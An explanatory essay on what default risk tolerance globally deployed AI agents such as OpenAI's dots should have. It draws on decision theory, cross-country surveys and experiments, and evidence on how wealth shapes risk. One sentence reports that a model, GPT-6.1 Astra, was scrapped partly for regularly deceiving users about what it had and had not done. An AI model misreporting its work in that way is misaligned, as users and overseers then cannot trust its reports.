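# Whose risk tolerance should be the default for globally deployed AI agents

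## What it means for an AI agent to have a risk tolerance

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as buying, booking or deleting, with little supervision. Few of those actions have a certain result. A cheap flight may leave too little time for the connection, and a file that looks like a duplicate may be the only good copy. The agent's risk attitude is how it weighs a surer result against a less certain one that may be better, and its risk tolerance is how much risk it accepts. Most people in research studies are risk averse, meaning they accept a lower average gain in exchange for more certainty. Software has a risk attitude in this sense if its choices are regular enough for an observer to describe the pattern, even if it has no feelings about danger.

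In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) raise the question of which attitude to risk AI agents should have, noting that recent work on aligning agents had not explicitly addressed it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities ran the project with a grant from OpenAI.

### Where the risk comes in

An agent's most common risk decision is whether to act or ask first. In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, Amanda Caswell contrasts an agent that finds a better deal on an internet bill with one that signs the user up to the new provider. A bad search wastes a minute, but a bad sign-up may leave the user with a contract. An agent that always asks runs a different risk, because its questions take up the user's time and the offer may lapse before the user reads them.

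Caswell was writing about dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026. They can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Users define what a dot may do on its own (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). Payments are more tightly controlled. Every purchase needs the user's approval and a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Steele (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total before approving, but that the goal is to give agents more control over time.

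An agent's risk attitude affects a purchase even when the user must approve it at checkout. If the agent drops every unfamiliar shop from its shortlist, the user never sees any cheaper offers from those shops.

Other tasks have the same structure with different stakes. Deleting a file brings a small, near-certain benefit and a slight chance of an irreversible loss. Placing an order now fixes the price, while waiting might bring a lower price or let the item sell out. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a travel planner choosing between two routes. With a long layover, the trip takes 14 hours with probability 0.4 and 16 hours with probability 0.6. With a short layover, it takes 8 hours with probability 0.4 and 20 hours with probability 0.6. Both routes average 15.2 hours, so a planner that considers only the average has no reason to prefer either, though many travellers would strongly prefer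 one.

### The unknown seller

Suppose an agent finds what its user wants at a shop it has never dealt with. With probability 0.9 the goods arrive and the user saves $100. With probability 0.1 the deal goes wrong and the user loses $500. The expected value is the average result over many such deals, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability:

EV = 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $500 = +$40

A risk-neutral agent considers only expected value, which is positive here, so it buys. An agent that weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains values the purchase at 90 − 50λ, so it refuses if λ is greater than 1.8.

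Both agents are competent and have the same facts about the seller, so their different choices reflect different risk tolerances rather than a mistake in arithmetic or a lack of research. Someone has to decide which agent the user gets.

Expected value favors the first agent, since $40 is more than nothing, but it leaves out a good deal, including the size of the possible loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two coin flips. One pays 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails; the other pays 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them.

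### What a risk attitude is not

An agent can refuse a deal because it estimates a high chance of trouble or because it is cautious about risk. If p is the chance that the unknown seller's deal goes wrong, the expected value is 100 − 600p, which falls below zero once p passes one in six. A perfectly risk-neutral agent that puts p at 20% expects to lose $20 and declines. Its refusal looks the same from outside as the loss-averse agent's, but the remedies differ. If an agent keeps buying from crooks because it cannot recognise a fake shop, lowering its risk tolerance will make it turn away honest sellers as well, without helping it tell them from the fakes.

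Risk tolerance is also distinct from taste. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. They agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant, which takes no reservations, and are certain to get one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate chooses the fashionable restaurant and Kate the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would make the same choice for both, and so serve one of them badly.

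Risk capacity is how large a loss someone can bear without serious harm, whatever their attitude to risk. A gambler who can't pay the rent due in two weeks is willing to take risks but has almost no capacity for them, while a millionaire who worries about parking fines has plenty of capacity but a cautious attitude. In the example of the unknown seller, the user's attitude affects whether they would want the deal, and their capacity affects how much losing the $500 would harm them.

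Safety covers much more than risk tolerance. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a Newsroom America article based on the newsletter Platformer, reports that OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Such deception is a fault whatever the agent's risk tolerance. Low risk tolerance doesn't prevent an agent from misreading an instruction and deleting the wrong folder, and an agent with high risk tolerance can still report honestly and stay within its permissions. The two topics overlap when an agent's risk tolerance is so high that it is dangerous in itself.

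### Kinds of caution

The usual scale for comparing risk attitudes is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person values exactly as much as a given gamble. The unknown seller's deal has a certainty equivalent of $40 for the risk-neutral agent. For an agent that counts losses double, the deal scores 90 − 100 = −10. A sure loss of $5 also scores −10, because the agent counts each dollar lost twice, so the deal's certainty equivalent is −$5. This agent would therefore rather have its user pay $4 to avoid the purchase than go through with it.

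The oldest account of caution rests on concave utility. Utility is a measure of how much an outcome is worth to someone, and it is concave in money when each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The agent then maximises expected utility, where w is what the user already has and x is the gain or loss:

EU = sum of p × u(w + x) over all outcomes

If the utility function is logarithmic and the user has $1,000, the deal's certainty equivalent drops from $40 to about $17. The agent is cautious about dollars but still buys. As the user gets richer, the certainty equivalent rises back towards $40.

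Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The comparison starts from a reference point, usually the way things stand now, and total wealth drops out of the picture. In its simplest form the value of a change x is

v(x) = x for a gain, and λx for a loss, with λ above 1

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this central to prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people actually choose. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite an experiment from that literature in which subjects were indifferent between nothing and a gamble with a 65% chance of winning 100 and a 35% chance of losing 100. If loss aversion alone explains their indifference, λ is 65/35, or about 1.86. People with that λ would turn down the unknown seller by a small margin.

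The same subjects were indifferent between a sure loss of 100 and an 80% chance of losing 200, although the gamble loses 160 on average. They were willing to accept a worse average outcome for a chance to avoid a certain loss. The simple formula above does not capture this, but prospect theory does by changing the shape of the value curve. An agent that copied this pattern would be cautious when shopping but might become reckless when trying to win back money it had lost.

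Probability weighting locates the caution in the odds. The agent multiplies each outcome by a decision weight w(p) in place of the probability itself, so that a 10% chance of disaster may count for more than 10%. The philosopher Lara Buchak has a version in which the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvement over it, after shrinking the probability of that improvement. Her working example squares the probability. For the unknown seller, the worst case is −$500 and the improvement is $600, with probability 0.9:

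−500 + 0.9² × 600 = −500 + 486 = −$14

So this agent also refuses, even though it has no special dislike of losses. Raising the probability to a power above 1 makes the agent cautious, a power below 1 makes it bold, and a power of 1 makes it rank options by expected value.

All of this assumes that the 0.1 is known. With a shop nobody has dealt with, it is a guess, and ambiguity aversion is the dislike of gambles whose probabilities are uncertain. One simple rule judges an option by its expected value under the least favourable probability the agent considers plausible:

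value = the lowest EV across the plausible probabilities

If the chance of trouble could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the deal's expected value ranges from +$70 to −$20, and an agent following the rule declines. Real agents will seldom have precise probabilities, so this kind of caution probably deserves more attention than it gets in examples with dice and coins.

### Which of these are rational

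Economists object least to concave utility, because it fits within expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. A second argument for the theory is that people who maximise expected utility do better in the long run than those who follow rival rules. Neither argument requires an agent to be risk-neutral about money. If a user's last $500 matters more to them than a fifth windfall of $500 would, a rational agent can take that into account.

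People make some choices that no utility function can explain. The economist Maurice Allais described the most famous ones in 1953. Offered $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most people take the sure million. Offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, most choose the chance of $5 million. Yet in both pairs, switching from the first option to the second means giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. Whatever utilities someone attaches to the sums, that switch is either an improvement both times or neither time.

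Kahneman and Tversky describe such choices without endorsing them. Buchak defends them. She argues that a person may reasonably care more about guaranteeing a decent outcome than about making a splendid one possible, and that this is a strategy for getting what they want rather than a mistake. The philosophers Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson object that her theory breaks a plausible rule that if you are indifferent between two options, you should also be indifferent to letting a coin choose between them. Their alternative weights outcomes according to how good or bad they are, and it allows more risk when the stakes are small.

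Loss aversion is harder to defend as a standard of good reasoning, because what counts as a loss can depend on the wording. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred the one that would certainly save 200, but when the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. A defender can fairly reply that losing money really does hurt and that this ought to count, but an agent can't consistently copy an attitude that changes with the phrasing. The orthodox objection to ambiguity aversion is that a rational chooser should settle on a best estimate and act on it. The usual reply is that a precise estimate drawn from almost no evidence is false precision.

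This dispute will not be settled before companies ship agents, and users arrive with their attitudes either way.

### One setting, many users

A default is the risk setting an agent uses when the user has chosen nothing. The permitted range is the set of settings a developer lets users choose from. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* gives an example of both. Agents that can change data in other systems need human approval for those actions by default, and the people who build the agents can alter that requirement. A developer can hardly avoid having a default, since even an agent that stops to ask about everything has a very cautious one.

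A default risk tolerance is distinct from the user's considered preference, which is what they would choose after understanding the options and reflecting on them. That preference can differ from both what the user says and what the user does. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which best explain their behaviour, and "deep" preferences, which would best serve their underlying values and are the hardest to find out. For example, a user who taps "approve" forty times without reading the requests probably hasn't shown that they like buying from unknown sellers, even if that is what they approved.

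ChatGPT's user count gives a rough idea of how many people one default might reach. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, but the number of individuals may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI's published counting method can count one person several times across accounts, devices and deleted cookies.

Far fewer of them have an agent that can spend money. *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026), an article in the South Korean outlet Wikitree, reports that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, business plans included. It also reports that AI's share of Black Friday payments was below 1%. Dots were first available to Pro subscribers. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers at no extra cost and gave those in the United States the wallet as well (Ortiz, 2026,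 *Dots opens up*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". Meta's consumer agent, Muse, is already free. Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, so it has its own reason to prefer an agent that buys readily.

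## How risk attitudes differ between countries and cultures

Average risk attitudes differ between countries, but people within any one country differ far more, and researchers have struggled to show that culture explains the national differences. If typical attitudes were very different from country to country, a single global default for AI agents would suit some countries and fail others.

### The Global Preference Survey

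Economists used to compare countries mostly by testing students. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) introduced the much larger Global Preference Survey. In 2012, the polling company Gallup surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries, which hold about 90% of the world's population. Gallup drew random samples of about 1,000 people in most of these countries and usually interviewed them face to face.

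Part of the interview was a staircase of five choices. In the German version, respondents first chose between €160 for sure and a draw with an equal chance of €300 or nothing. The next sure offer was €80 for those who took the money and €240 for those who took the draw. Each answer halved the remaining range, so five answers narrowed most people's certainty equivalents to a range of about €10. For example, someone who accepts €160, prefers the draw to €80, accepts €120, prefers the draw to €100 and accepts €110 values the draw at between €100 and €110. That is less than its expected value of €150, so this person is risk averse.

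The money was hypothetical, and Falk and colleagues rescaled the sums so that the prize was about the same share of median income in every country. This makes the answers comparable, but they only cover stakes proportional to local incomes. A respondent in Malawi who takes large risks on this question hasn't shown that they would risk the $500 at stake with the unknown seller, because $500 is a far larger share of a typical income there than in Germany.

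Interviewers also asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they were to take risks in general. The final score combines the two answers, after putting both on a common scale:

risk taking = 0.473 × staircase result + 0.527 × self-rating

The weights come from a trial in which 409 German undergraduates made choices for real money and answered candidate survey questions. The team kept the questions that best predicted the real choices and set the weights by regression. A question that works on German students need not work equally well in rural Cambodia, and a pilot with 10 to 15 people in each of 22 countries could catch only the obvious problems. For example, the word "lottery" troubled some Muslim participants, so the team changed it to "draw". Somewhat reassuringly, people with higher scores were more likely to run their own business and to smoke, and Falk and colleagues found broadly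 similar links across countries. These links were modest, with a score one standard deviation higher associated with a chance of self-employment about 2.7 percentage points higher.

The scores have a world mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so someone who scores +1 is more willing to take risks than roughly 84% of people. The regional averages are much closer to 0.

| Region | Countries | Average risk taking, in standard deviations |
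|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11 | +0.34 |
| North Africa and Middle East | 9 | +0.16 |
| United States, Canada and Australia | 3 | +0.15 |
| South America | 13 | −0.03 |
| South and East Asia | 13 | −0.10 |
| Western Europe | 11 | −0.11 |
| Eastern Europe | 16 | −0.12 |

All ten of the most risk-tolerant countries are in Africa or the Middle East, while China, Japan and South Korea are consistently risk averse. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk Taking Across the Life Span* reports a similar pattern from a separate study of 77 countries. Risk taking was higher, and varied less with age, in countries such as Nigeria, Mali and Pakistan.

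### What the 9% figure means

Falk and colleagues compared risk taking in all 2,850 pairs of countries and found a significant difference (at the 1% level) in 78% of them. A significant difference can still be hardly noticeable among individuals, because with 1,000 people in each sample, a gap of only about 0.11 standard deviations is enough for significance. With a gap that size, a random person from the more risk-tolerant country would outscore a random person from the more cautious one about 53% of the time.

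A better guide is the share of the variation between individuals that lies between countries, which is 9.0%. To get it, the team split the variance of the scores, their average squared distance from the world mean, into two parts:

total variance (1.00) = variance between country averages (0.09) + variance within countries (0.91)

Country averages for risk tolerance have a standard deviation of 0.30, while people within a country have one of about 0.95. If you guess a stranger's score using their national average instead of the world average, your typical error falls from 1.00 to 0.95.

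Even the regions that differ most overlap a great deal. The average score for sub-Saharan Africa is 0.45 higher than for Western Europe. If scores follow a normal distribution, the difference between two random people, one from each region, has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.91), or about 1.35. The gap between the averages is 0.33 of that standard deviation, so the person from sub-Saharan Africa would be more willing to take risks in about 63% of pairs, compared with 50% if the regions had the same average.

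Knowing a person's other demographics as well as their country may not help much. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* gave eight language models the demographics, location and language of about 70,000 of the survey's respondents and had the models predict their answers. The predictions agreed only modestly with individuals' actual answers.

There is an important caveat about the 9%. People answer survey questions carelessly, or differently on different days, and all of that noise counts as variation within countries. Averaging over 1,000 people removes most of it from the national figures. Correcting for noise therefore raises the national share:

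corrected national share = measured share ÷ fraction of the variance that is not noise

When researchers put questions like these to the same people twice, the two sets of answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. If 60% of the variance is real and the rest is noise, the national share rises from 9% to 15%, and the 63% in the comparison above becomes about 67%. If the correlation is only 0.33, which Falk and colleagues call a very conservative assumption, the national share is about 27% and the comparison figure is about 74%. Countries would account for half of the real variation only if noise made up more than four-fifths of the measured variation.

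Some of the noise is visible in the records. In Vietnam, the last question on the most risk-seeking branch of the staircase contained an error, and Falk and colleagues report that 118 of the 1,000 respondents reached it. To get there, they had to prefer an even chance of the prize to the whole prize for certain, which no ordinary attitude to risk explains. A few of them may enjoy gambling, but it seems more likely that most had misunderstood the question or wanted the interview to end.

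Errors can also inflate the national share. The team declined to compare self-rated maths ability across countries because people in different places might interpret the scale differently. The same worry applies to the risk self-rating, which makes up more than half of the score. Fieldwork mistakes also affected whole groups. In Uganda, 132 people interviewed in one local language were told the prize was ten times its correct size, which would make almost anyone appear willing to take risks. In the United Arab Emirates, the sample left out non-Arabs, who are more than half of the adult population. So 9% is probably too low, but the corrected figures are inexact too.

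### Choices for real money

A single score from cautious to bold also hides the fact that the same person may seek some risks and avoid others, for example by buying lottery tickets and insurance in the same week. *All over the map* (l'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) reports paid experiments with 2,939 students in 30 countries, designed to separate the parts of a risk attitude.

Each student completed a series of lists on paper. Each list compared one gamble, such as an even chance of €20 or nothing, with sure amounts that rose in equal steps from the gamble's worst outcome to its best. The point where the student switched from the gamble to the sure amount gave the certainty equivalent. The analysis used 28 gambles: 14 over gains, 13 over losses and one that mixed the two. At the end, the experimenters picked one choice at random and paid it out. They adjusted all sums to have the same purchasing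 power in each country, and a student who always chose the option with the higher expected value would earn about €18 on average for an hour's work. For gambles over losses, students first received enough money to cover the worst result, so they could not lose their own. This is standard practice, but losing money an experimenter has just provided may hurt less than losing one's own.

The model is a version of prospect theory in which value is proportional to money, except that losses count λ times as much as gains. Everything else about a person's attitude goes into how they weight probabilities:

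w(p) = exp(−β × (−ln p)^α)

The parameter α measures sensitivity to probability. When α and β are both 1, the formula returns the true probability. As α falls, people distinguish less between odds in the middle of the range. For gains, β measures pessimism, so a higher β lowers the weight on winning. Across all the students, α was 0.60 and β was 0.91 for gains, α was 0.64 and β was 0.94 for losses, and λ was 1.94.

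With these numbers, a one-in-eight chance of €20 is worth about €4.90 to the average student, nearly twice its expected value of €2.50. A seven-in-eight chance is worth about €15.30, less than its expected value of €17.50. An even chance is worth €9.70, close to its expected value of €10. The average student therefore seeks risk when a gain is unlikely and avoids it when a gain is very likely. The pattern reverses for losses, so this student would pay about €4.40 to avoid a one-in-eight chance of losing €20.

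The unknown seller fares badly under these parameters. The 90% chance of saving $100 counts as 79%, and the 10% chance of losing $500 counts as 20%, which gives

0.79 × 100 − 1.94 × 0.20 × 500 ≈ −$115

The stakes are much larger than the roughly €20 in the experiment, so the exact figure means little. Still, with loss aversion alone, the deal would have been valued at only about −$7, so most of the reluctance comes from overweighting a small chance of trouble.

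L'Haridon and Vieider found this general pattern among students in all 30 countries they studied. In each country, the students were loss averse and less than fully sensitive to probabilities. Pessimism about gains varied more. It was highest in Germany, Australia and the United States, and nearly as high in most other rich countries and India. Brazil, Malaysia, Tunisia, Vietnam and the United Kingdom were in the middle, and students in Ethiopia, Peru, Nicaragua and Nigeria were the least pessimistic. The pattern for losses was less regular. Guatemalan students weighted the probabilities of losses almost correctly, while students in Cambodia and Nigeria barely distinguished between different probabilities.

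Students in poorer countries took more risks on average, whether the gamble involved gains or losses, but they also tended to be more loss averse. This makes it hard to describe a country as simply "bold". In a gamble where the worst outcome is winning nothing, only the willingness to take risks matters. But many of an AI agent's decisions, such as purchases, can leave the user better or worse off, and in those decisions the two tendencies have opposite effects.

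The share of variation that nationality explains also differs by parameter. The student's country explained 13.3% of the variation in pessimism about gains and 6.4% in the corresponding parameter for losses. It explained over 30% of the variation in sensitivity to probabilities and a similar share in loss aversion. These shares may be too high for whole populations, because students in one university are more alike than their compatriots. But they suggest that the survey's 9% applies to overall willingness to take risks, and that nationality may be more informative about how people respond to probabilities and losses.

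It is doubtful that a product should copy national differences in sensitivity to probabilities. Students with higher grades were more sensitive, and students of the social sciences and humanities were less sensitive than economics students, at least for gains. L'Haridon and Vieider suspect that exposure to formal mathematics, or selection by mathematical ability, explains the gap between fields of study. If the same is true between countries, part of the national difference reflects practice with numbers, and people might well abandon that part of their risk attitude on reflection.

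Students are an odd group to use for comparing countries, particularly where few people attend university. The best check comes from Ethiopia, the poorest country in the experiment and one of the most risk tolerant. A team that included Vieider gave similar tasks to a representative sample of rural Ethiopians, who had attitudes much like the Ethiopian students' and were also more risk tolerant than the Western students.

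### Combining the data sets

In both the survey and the experiment, participants from sub-Saharan Africa were generally more willing to take risks, and those from Western Europe comparatively cautious. The results differ for some rich English-speaking countries. The United States, Canada and Australia together average +0.15 in the survey, which is more risk-tolerant than the world mean, but American and Australian students were among the most pessimistic about gains in the experiment.

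Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, compared the main international data sets and merged them into one that covers 116 countries and includes the Global Preference Survey and the World Values Survey, among other sources. They found broadly similar patterns around the world, but some systematic divergences between methods of measurement. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary from the research centre behind the paper, the ranking of countries is remarkably stable across representative samples. The national differences are therefore unlikely to come only from how one survey worded its questions.

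But a stable ranking doesn't establish what the questions measure. The World Values Survey item asks people how much they resemble someone who values adventure and taking risks and wants an exciting life. Many people who would never go bungee jumping are comfortable buying from an unfamiliar shop. Falk and colleagues found a country-level correlation of only 0.32 between this item and their own measure across 47 countries.

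The choice of method can change which factors appear to explain differences between countries. An earlier analysis of the Global Preference Survey found that national risk taking was strongly related to genetic diversity within countries and only weakly to income. L'Haridon and Vieider found the reverse in their experiments. They suggest that a question about "willingness to take risks" measures more than risk preferences in the economist's sense, including attitudes to situations with unknown odds. Those attitudes also matter for an agent dealing with unknown sellers, so the survey question may have some advantages despite being less precise.

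*Ancient Origins of the Global Variation in Economic Preferences*, by Becker, Enke and Falk, compared pairs of populations and found that the longer ago their ancestors separated, the more their preferences differ today. Becker and colleagues later found the same for risk taking and patience in the larger, merged data set. They read this as a sign that parents and communities pass attitudes down over very long periods, and that past environmental conditions, such as the stability of the climate, helped shape those attitudes.

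That reading is plausible, but populations that separated long ago also tend to live far apart, under different climates, governments and economies. Any of these could be what makes their attitudes differ today. The measure also predicts only how much two populations will differ, not which will be more willing to take risks.

### How much of this is culture

To show that culture makes a nation cautious, a researcher needs a measure of culture that is separate from caution. Many have used the scales of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored countries mainly from surveys of IBM employees. None of the four questions on his uncertainty avoidance scale involves a gamble, although the name sounds like risk aversion. The questions cover how often people feel nervous or tense, how good their health is, whether a good manager needs a precise answer to every question from subordinates,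 and whether employees should ever break company rules.

Given those questions, it is a little surprising that Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance scale predicts risk-taking at all. Falk and colleagues found that people in countries with higher scores tend to be less willing to take risks, with a rank correlation of −0.38 across 62 countries. But the scale fits whole regions badly. In the Global Preference Survey, people in African and South American countries are more willing to take risks than their scores would suggest, and people in large parts of Europe and Asia are less willing.

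The economists Marc Oliver Rieger, Mei Wang and Thorsten Hens gave hypothetical gambles to economics students in 53 countries and attributed the national differences mostly to uncertainty avoidance, one of Hofstede's cultural scales. L'Haridon and Vieider object to how they measured risk attitudes. The students said how much they would pay for gambles over gains. Anyone who pays for a gamble can lose money, so the answers mix loss aversion with attitudes to gains. In l'Haridon and Vieider's own data, Hofstede's scales explained almost nothing. A lack of cultural variety is unlikely to be the reason, because they had used the same scales to choose a varied set of countries.

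Other markers of culture also predict risk attitudes poorly. L'Haridon and Vieider found no difference between Catholics and Protestants, though earlier studies had disagreed about which group is more cautious. In the Global Preference Survey, individualism correlates strongly with patience (0.65) but hardly at all with risk taking (−0.01).

In 1998, the psychologists Elke Weber and Christopher Hsee asked people in China, Poland, Germany and the United States how much they would pay for risky financial options and how risky the options seemed. The Chinese respondents appeared less risk averse than the Americans, but mostly because they saw less risk in the options. Once Weber and Hsee accounted for perceived risk, attitudes towards it were much the same in all four countries.

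Their explanation, the cushion hypothesis, is that people in collectivist societies can expect relatives and friends to help if a gamble fails. A loss is less dangerous for someone with that support, so they have reason to see less danger in it. In a follow-up study, Chinese students took more risks than Americans with investments but not with medical or academic decisions. This fits the hypothesis fairly well, because relatives can lend money after a bad investment but can't take an exam on a student's behalf.

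Later evidence is mixed. L'Haridon and Vieider note that differences in national income could also explain the 1998 results, and they found Chinese students only slightly less pessimistic about gains than American ones. The Global Preference Survey puts China among the risk-averse countries and, as noted, shows no link between individualism and risk taking. But risk taking is higher in countries with stronger family ties, measured by how much importance people give to their families, with a correlation of 0.34 across 49 countries. None of this is a clean test of whether family support encourages risk taking. People in the survey's draw might win nothing but could not lose money, so their families had very little to cushion.

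Weber and Hsee's distinction between perceived risk and attitude toward that risk matters for an AI agent even if their account of China is wrong. Two people with the same risk attitude can still need different decisions if only one has parents who would cover a bad investment. An agent that relied on nationality would miss this difference. It might take risks for a Chinese user who has no family to help and avoid them for a German user whose family would cover the losses.

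## How wealth and circumstances change the risks people accept

Savings can protect people from a bad investment, as can relatives who would cover the loss. Within most countries, people with more money take slightly more risks, which seems natural because they can afford to lose more. But people in poorer countries are on average more willing to take risks than people in richer ones, so a developer can't assume that users in poor countries want a cautious agent.

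### One attitude, different amounts of money

Wealth can change the right decision without changing anyone's attitude. The unknown seller offers a 90% chance of saving $100 and a 10% chance of losing $500. Suppose every user has logarithmic utility, so that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice as much money. A user who has w dollars should accept if

0.9 × ln(w + 100) + 0.1 × ln(w − 500) > ln(w)

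With $1,000, the left side is 6.924 and the right side is 6.908, so the user accepts. With $600, the left side is 6.356 and the right side is 6.397, so the user refuses. The user switches from refusing to accepting at about $730.

| Money the user has | Certainty equivalent of the deal | Highest chance of trouble the user would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | −$24 | 7.9% |
| $730 | about $0 | 10.0% |
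| $1,000 | +$17 | 12.1% |
| $2,000 | +$31 | 14.5% |
| $10,000 | +$38 | 16.2% |

A risk setting that ignores wealth serves some users badly even when it matches their attitude to risk. Every user in the table has the same attitude, but an agent that learned it perfectly from the user with $1,000 could make the same purchase for the user with $600, who would find it as bad as losing $24 for certain. If the agent instead refused the purchase for everyone, the user with $10,000 would lose the equivalent of $38.

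It is less clear what to count as w. Someone with $600 in the bank, a secure salary and a credit card is much better placed than someone with $600 and nothing else. If w includes everything a person will ever earn, almost everyone in a rich country has far more than $730 and should accept. The calculation matters most for people who can't borrow against future pay.

The effect of wealth also depends on the kind of caution. An agent that weights losses twice as heavily as gains refuses this deal for both a millionaire and a student.

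An unsteady income can have the same effect as a low one. Suppose the user with $1,000 does irregular work and is equally likely to end the month $400 better or worse off, whatever happens with the seller. They still have $1,000 on average, but they should now refuse the deal, because it would hurt them more if they had $600 than it would help them if they had $1,400. Economists call the unavoidable uncertainty in this user's income background risk.

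### Richer people, poorer countries

*Growth, entrepreneurship, and risk-tolerance* (Bouchouicha and Vieider, 2019) is the largest study of the reversal. It uses the World Values Survey question about adventure and risk, which about 107,000 people in 78 countries answered. Respondents also said which tenth of their country's income distribution their household belonged to.

When the two economists put personal and national income into one regression, risk tolerance rose with household income but fell with the country's GDP per head. A household income one standard deviation higher was associated with a risk-tolerance score 0.07 standard deviations higher, and a doubling of GDP per head with a score about 0.08 lower. The effects were smaller (0.04 and 0.06) but kept their signs after the economists allowed for age, sex, education and several features of the countries. The younger populations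 of poor countries therefore don't explain the result, even though young people take more risks.

These tendencies are slight. The correlation between a country's average risk tolerance and the logarithm of its GDP per head was −0.34, so national income accounts for about 11% of the variation between country averages. Social class made a bigger difference than a step up in income. People who called themselves upper class scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in risk tolerance than those who called themselves working or lower class.

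Bouchouicha and Vieider tested whether answers to the adventure question predict choices about money. They put the question to 455 people in the Indian state of Karnataka, who also chose between sure sums and a 50% chance of winning 450 rupees. For each step up the question's six-point scale, the sure sum people considered equal in value to the gamble was about 8 rupees higher. This link is weak, but the adventure question predicted the choices better than the more common question about general willingness to take risks.

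*The Cultural Geography of Choice* reports the same two patterns in merged data from 116 countries. People with higher incomes tend to be more willing to take risks, but average willingness is often lower in more developed countries. The country-level pattern is weak in the Global Preference Survey alone.

Many studies have found that richer people take more risks than poorer people in the same country, but several found no link, and one Danish study found the opposite.

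### Why poorer countries might be bolder

University students in poor countries tend to come from relatively rich families, but this can't explain the reversal, because the rural Ethiopians mentioned earlier were also more risk-tolerant than Western students. In *Measuring risk preferences in rural Ethiopia*, Vieider, Beyene and colleagues (2018) tested 504 heads of household, most of whom lived on less than $2 a day. Interviewers laid out banknotes beside coloured ping-pong balls to show the odds of winning 40 birr, worth about $6 in purchasing power.

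On average, participants valued an even chance of the prize at 23 birr, more than its expected value of 20. About 38% of them at least once put a lower value on a better chance of the same prize, which suggests some confusion. But confusion alone can't explain the high average, because people who chose at random or drifted to the middle of the list would have valued the even chance at 20 birr on average.

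Better-off households were more willing to take risks within this sample as well. Vieider and colleagues used land as a stand-in for income, and an extra 1.6 hectares (one standard deviation) was associated with certainty equivalents about 4% higher. Livestock and housing showed no clear link with risk taking.

Farmers in southern Vietnam who faced similar choices were risk neutral on average, and so more willing to take risks than American students. Farmers with higher incomes took more risks, but wealthier farmers did not. *Risk and time preferences* (Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen, 2010) had found no link between household income and risk tolerance in Vietnamese villages, though people in villages with higher average incomes were less loss averse. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement.

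All of the Ethiopian choices involved gains. For deals that can leave people worse off, the reversal may disappear, because students in poorer countries are also more loss averse. Under the parameters that l'Haridon and Vieider fitted to their student data, a male student in a country as rich as the United States would value the unknown seller's deal at about −$37, and one in a country with a twentieth of that income per head would value it at about −$129. These amounts are rough, but the reversal does not show that users in poor countries want an agent that readily risks their money.

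Two theories of economic growth predict that people in poorer countries will be more risk tolerant. Oded Galor and Stelios Michalopoulos argue that risk-tolerant people once had more surviving children, who inherited or learned their attitude. As countries grow rich and children become more expensive to raise, risk-tolerant people are the first to have fewer. Poor countries started this change later, so more of their people should still be risk tolerant. Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti instead argue that parents encourage risk tolerance where running a business pays well, and perhaps also where life is dangerous and children need to be ready for it.

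Bouchouicha and Vieider found little support for the upbringing theory. Neither past growth nor the extra income of the self-employed reliably predicted national risk tolerance once they accounted for institutions and geography. They found more support for the fertility theory, since risk-tolerant people in rich countries have fewer children than their compatriots, and this link is weaker in poorer countries. But the theory also requires that risk-tolerant people once had more children than others, and the estimated link between risk tolerance and number of children is positive only below a GDP per head of about $2,900, a range that included six countries in the data.

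Background risk doesn't explain the national pattern either. A farmer with no insurance against drought already faces more uncertainty than an office worker in Germany. Standard theory predicts that the farmer will be more cautious about additional risks, which is the opposite of the national pattern. Background risk might, however, help explain why poorer people are more cautious than richer people in the same country.

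### Does poverty make people cautious?

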